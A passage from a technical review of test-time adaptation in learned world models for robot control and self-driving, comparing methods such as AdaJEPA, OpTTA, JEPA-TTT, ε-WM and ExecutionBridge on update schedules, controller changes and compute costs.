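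The standard version may also have updated too rarely. It waits for 64 new samples before each update, so with 50-step episodes it updates roughly once every two episodes. The agent in the persistence test needed only eight samples per update and scored higher, at 0.729, even though it used no data from earlier episodes. The extra updates probably explain the difference, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

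Continued training could also lower scores when the dynamics had not changed. On the two-joint arm with its original dynamics, the best score fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.95, while block pushing improved from 0.27 to 0.36. None of the runs included a second change or a return to the old dynamics. After a second change, outdated samples in the growing store could slow relearning, as DreamerV3's old data did.

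### What the three methods take for granted

All three methods keep updating the transition model whether or not the environment has changed, so none of them needs a change detector. They differ in how they specify the task and in their assumptions about how long a change will last.

| | AdaJEPA | OpTTA | JEPA-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines the task | Goal image | Goal image | Reward head with fixed parameters |
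| Rewards needed | None | None | Task scores in training, none in deployment |
| Data for each update | Last five transitions | Last five transitions and the planner's candidates | Samples from the whole deployment |
| How long an update lasts | One episode | One episode | The whole deployment |
| What can adapt | Predictor and encoder | Predictor and encoder | Predictor only |

Resetting the model between episodes limits the damage from a bad update and suits conditions that differ from one episode to the next, such as the shape of the block. Keeping the updates suits a lasting change, such as a worn motor. The experiments test each approach on the kind of change it suits, so they don't show how well JEPA-TTT would work with a different block in every episode.

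They also don't test a passage that closes after training while the images look the same. The new mazes in *AdaJEPA* come closest, but the agent could see their walls. After the agent hits an invisible barrier, a gradient step could make the model predict that moving forward fails at that spot, or that it fails more generally. The more general change would make the model's predictions worse in places where nothing has changed.

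### Fast and slow corrections

If a gust of wind pushes a robot aside, taking a gradient step on that single surprising observation could make the model's next predictions worse. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the correction into a fast part that fades and a slow part that lasts. Its model predicts physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds instead of latent states.

The model reads the robot's last 64 steps and compares each of its predictions with what happened. The error updates two short lists of numbers, which smaller networks turn into corrections:

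- The fast state moves quickly after an error and loses 20 per cent of its size at each step.
- The slow state builds up under repeated errors and does not fade. Its updates are smaller when the model judges the errors to be noisy.

The errors also shift weight between three internal predictors. No network parameters change during deployment, so adaptation requires no gradients. But the networks that compute the corrections must first train on robots whose dynamics change, whereas the JEPA methods start with a model of a single environment.

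During simulation, the planner receives no new observations, and the fast state shrinks to about a tenth of its size after ten steps while the slow state stays the same. In the tests, removing the fast correction mainly increased errors at the first predicted step, and removing the slow one mainly increased errors at the fortieth. On five simulated datasets, ε-WM's average error was 16 to 34 per cent lower than that of the best of ten other models.

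A control test used a simulated running robot whose disabled joint changed twice during each episode. All models used the same CEM planner. ε-WM achieved an average return of 93.1, 13.8 higher than the next best model. Models with lower prediction errors tended to achieve higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across the eleven models. This link between prediction error and return is closer than in some of the earlier studies, but it comes from one task.

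In the prediction tests, ε-WM cleared its memories before processing each 64-step history. A robot that used it this way would have to infer a failed joint again from each history. That is easy as long as the joint affects every step, but a barrier the robot last touched 100 steps ago would not affect the corrections.

### When the low-level controller changes

In a self-driving car, the planner usually chooses a path, and a separate controller turns it into steering and acceleration. A world model trained with one controller implicitly learns how the car follows a planned path. If engineers install a different controller, the same plan produces a different movement, even with the same road and planner.

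One obvious repair is to predict the path the car will actually take and give the world model that path instead of the plan. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Are Not Executions*, found that this barely helped, raising the average score over ten new controllers on the NAVSIM driving benchmark by 0.048 points, from 87.976.

The model takes a planned turn as its input, so giving it the real turn instead removes little of the error. Suppose the model learned from a controller that achieved 90 per cent of each planned turn, and the new controller achieves 80 per cent. For a planned turn of 10 degrees, the model predicts 9 degrees, but the real turn is 8. If the model receives 8 degrees as its input, it still applies the old controller's 10 per cent shortfall and predicts 7.2 degrees, which reduces the error only from 1 degree to 0.8.

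The alternative, ExecutionBridge, leaves the plan unchanged and corrects the predicted latent state of the car. One network uses pairs of planned and executed paths to summarise how the new controller behaves, and another uses this summary to adjust the prediction. Both are trained in advance on other controllers, so they need no parameter updates at deployment. In tests on five controllers, the method worked about as well with 64 pairs as with 1,024.

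ExecutionBridge raised the average score by 0.613 points. In scenes where the original planner scored below 80, it raised the average from 32.0 to 46.1, while replacing the plan with the predicted path raised it to 36.5. Because the original planner had failed in these scenes, almost any change in its choices could be expected to help, but the comparison between the two methods is still informative.

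The original planner lost only about 0.2 points with the new controllers, averaging 87.976 compared with 88.2 in the standard benchmark. ExecutionBridge also gained 0.6 points in the standard benchmark, so most of its average gain must come from scoring plans better in general rather than from undoing harm caused by the new controllers.

### Computation for updating and for searching

An agent with a fixed time for each decision must divide that time between updating its model and searching with it. The papers on these methods provide little evidence about the best division, because they kept the planning budget per decision constant within their comparisons. AdaJEPA and OpTTA used 200 candidates, ten rounds of CEM and a horizon of five model steps. JEPA-TTT used 256 candidates, six rounds and the same horizon, while the control test of ε-WM used 500 candidates, five rounds and a horizon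 of 30 steps. ExecutionBridge was tested with planners that each scored 256 candidate paths.

Mete and colleagues measured how long updating and planning take. The table gives the times in milliseconds per replan for the block-pushing task on a single graphics processor. For LeWorldModel, the planning time includes running the simulated environment.

| Model | Planning | AdaJEPA update | OpTTA update, 200 candidates | OpTTA update, best 30 candidates |
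|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 118 | 23 | 45 | 47 |
| Temporal straightening | 379 | 10 | 31 | 31 |
| DINO-WM | 2,955 | 16 | 2,278 | 349 |

With temporal straightening, the planner scores 2,000 action sequences in 379 milliseconds. If search time grew in proportion to the number of sequences, the planner could score about 50 more in the time AdaJEPA's update takes, and about 160 more in the time OpTTA's takes. With DINO-WM, OpTTA's full update takes as long as nearly eight rounds of CEM. Using only the 30 best candidates makes that update much faster, but on the reaching task with LeWorldModel it lowered success from 75.3 to 70.7 per cent.

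An update can also save time by reducing the number of replans. With LeWorldModel and temporal straightening, OpTTA used less computation per solved task than AdaJEPA, even though each of its updates took longer.

These papers did not give the frozen planner extra search time to match the time spent updating the model. If the model was badly wrong, extra search would probably have been a poor substitute for updating it, as in Tian and colleagues' door task, where more rounds of CEM made the plans worse.

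*AdaJEPA* provides the closest available comparison, testing both CEM and a planner that follows the model's gradient in new mazes. On the block-pushing task, with the same type of model, the gradient planner took about 3.1 seconds per replan and CEM took 0.24 seconds. In the new mazes, switching from CEM to the slower gradient planner raised the frozen model's success rate from 49.3 to 53.3 per cent. Updating the first predictor block raised the success rate to 70.7 per cent with CEM and 78.7 per cent with the gradient planner. The update added more than 21 points with either planner and took about 0.03 seconds per replan. The two planners also search in different ways, so this is not a clean test of the planning budget.

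A larger search budget could help an agent with an updated model more than one with a frozen model, because more of the updated model's predictions are right. It could also cancel some of the benefit of updating, because the updates correct the model mainly around actions the agent has taken, and a wider search considers actions less like those. Separating these effects would require testing both models with small and large budgets in the same changed environment.
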